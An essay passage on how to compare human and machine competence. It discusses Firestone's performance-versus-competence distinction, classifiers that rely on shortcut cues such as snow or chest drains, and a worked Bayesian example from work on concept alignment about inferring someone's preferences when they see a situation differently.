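Psychologists have a different reason for caution about strange mistakes. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows, its competence, from what it does in a test, its performance. Babies apparently know something about falling, because in experiments they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They still drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, because they can't control their hands very well.

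Image classifiers can fail tests for similarly superficial reasons. Researchers have made patterns of bars and swirls that look meaningless to people but that a network confidently labels "crossword puzzle". The network has to choose from a fixed list with no entry for "looks a bit like a crossword but isn't one", so its answer doesn't necessarily show that it has an odd concept of a crossword. Zhou and Firestone therefore restricted people in the same way, showing them each pattern with the network's label and one or more others from its list, such as "bagel" or "starfish", and asking them to choose. People agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

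So the strangeness came partly from the list of labels, much as adding the label "child" changed CLIP's label for a photograph of a boy. The experiment doesn't show that the network could have distinguished the pattern from a real crossword if it had been given that option. Agreement can also be above chance but far from complete. To test this further, researchers could add "none of these" to the network's list, train it on some meaningless patterns, and test it on patterns made by another method.

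Firestone treats the preference for texture in the same way. Many networks label a cat with elephant skin "elephant". When researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the class, the networks used shape and answered "cat". He concludes that networks could always classify by shape but had never needed to. This credits the original networks with too much, because the training changed them. His own example of missing competence is an English speaker who doesn't understand Mandarin. Most English speakers could learn Mandarin, but they lack the competence until they do.

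A system can also perform well without the competence we would assume, as the grass detector does. And some differences between people and machines remain after researchers have ruled out every other explanation they can think of. Firestone cites a 2018 study in which nine convolutional networks had to decide whether two simple shapes were the same. The labels were identical for people and networks, and sharper eyesight could not explain why people did better. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone draws this conclusion only for networks of that kind, and it would be unwise to extend it to the much larger models that have appeared since.

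His test gives mixed results on the cases already described. The small model LLaVA-OneVision-S is a good candidate for hidden competence, because its image network seemed to register a fifth leg that the complete model missed. The wolf classifier is a poor candidate, since it worked from edges and patches of colour, and there is no sign that it could tell a wolf's face from a husky's but was prevented from doing so.

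Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, and reports that when researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, the alterations needed to turn a "cat" into a "dog" made the cat look doglike to people too. Blurring X-rays might likewise make a network behave more like a radiologist without giving it a radiologist's reason for ignoring the traces of a hospital's equipment. Even if radiologists ignore these traces only because they can't see them, a radiologist who could see them would not count them as pneumonia. At most, she would use them to guess where the patient had been.

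Such comparisons should examine human performance as closely as the machine's. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) calls scoring a nonhuman against an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation". Real people make mistakes, as the Waymo remote worker did.

### What follows from the label

Someone who relies on a classifier mainly needs to know whether the unusual cue changes what she may conclude from its answer. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients in an emergency department have a collapsed lung, and none has a chest drain yet. A doctor believes that her software detects 9 of the 10 and raises a false alarm for 9 of the other 90. It would give 82 patients a negative answer, and one of them would have a collapsed lung, a risk of about 1.2%. If the software looked only for drains, it would give all 100 patients a negative answer, and the risk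 after a negative answer would still be 10%. The real network was not this bad, but a doctor who assumed that it used her criteria would make the same kind of mistake.

In other uses, the cue makes no difference. If every wolf in a photographer's collection is in snow and every husky is indoors, sorting by snow puts the right pictures in each folder. The practical test therefore gives an answer only for a particular use. The answer can change with the use, as it did when the driving model that confused pedestrians with red lights was installed in an ambulance.

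*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* analyses a similar mistake, in which an observer misjudges how a person sees a situation and so infers the wrong goal. In its main example, Alice prefers the bakery to the fast food place but doesn't know that she can reach the bakery through an unlocked building. Suppose we watch her on three days. On the first, an open street leads to the bakery, and she goes there. On the other two, the only way to the bakery is through the building, and she goes to the fast food place. The table gives the probability of these three walks if Alice does what we would expect of her 95% of the time, which is an invented figure.

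| | Alice prefers the bakery | Alice prefers fast food |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the building is open | 0.95 × 0.05² ≈ 0.002 | 0.05 × 0.95² ≈ 0.045 |
| She doesn't know | 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 | 0.05 × 0.95² ≈ 0.045 |

An observer watches the three walks, starting with no opinion about her tastes. If he takes for granted that she knows about the building, he uses only the first row, and the odds are 19 to 1 that she prefers fast food. If he thinks it equally likely that she doesn't know, he averages the two rows, and the same walks give odds of about 9.5 to 1 that she prefers the bakery.

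Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse an observer can do by ignoring the person's picture of the situation:

gap ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · d.

Here R_max is the size of the largest reward, γ is the value of a reward one step later compared with the same reward now, and d measures the largest difference between the person's picture of where actions lead and the truth. The upper limit rises steeply as γ approaches 1, and for Alice it is too high to be informative. If she thinks an open door is locked, d takes its maximum value of 2, and with γ at 0.9 the formula allows a gap of 180 times the largest reward. But at that γ no two plans can differ by more than 20 times the largest reward, so the example is better evidence than the formula.

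In the experiment, 98% or 99% of the 100 participants correctly inferred the walker's preference in each of the three easier scenarios, and 70% did in the hard one, which matches Alice's situation. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method, which infers beliefs and preferences together, and at 0.76 with the standard one, though each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions had told participants that a walker might not notice the shortcuts, and one of the two questions was whether this walker had noticed them. The result is therefore good evidence that most people can allow for someone else's view of a situation after a reminder, but weaker evidence that they do so unprompted.

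Another example in the paper comes closer to a difference in concepts than Alice's ignorance of a door does. A pedestrian who doesn't distinguish the bike lane from the pavement may stand in it, and a naive observer could conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. He misreads her because they divide the street differently.

The argument also applies to a classifier, with the roles reversed. The doctor is now the observer, and the software has the unusual concepts. She should consider what the software might be responding to as well as what might be wrong with the patient. But a classifier that only labels X-rays has no goals for her to infer, so this part of the argument supports checking its concepts but doesn't bear on its values.

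Driving software is closer to the original, because it tracks people and predicts what they are trying to do. Waymo's cars wrongly predicted that the drivers of stopped school buses were trying to leave. This was a mistake about a goal, but there is no sign that it involved a false assumption about the drivers' beliefs.

The joint method also needs a list of the ways a person might see the situation. Rane and colleagues had such a list, because they designed the mazes and knew that a walker would either notice the shortcuts or miss them. They acknowledge that real settings have countless more features. An observer who hadn't thought of the unlocked building would still conclude that Alice prefers fast food.
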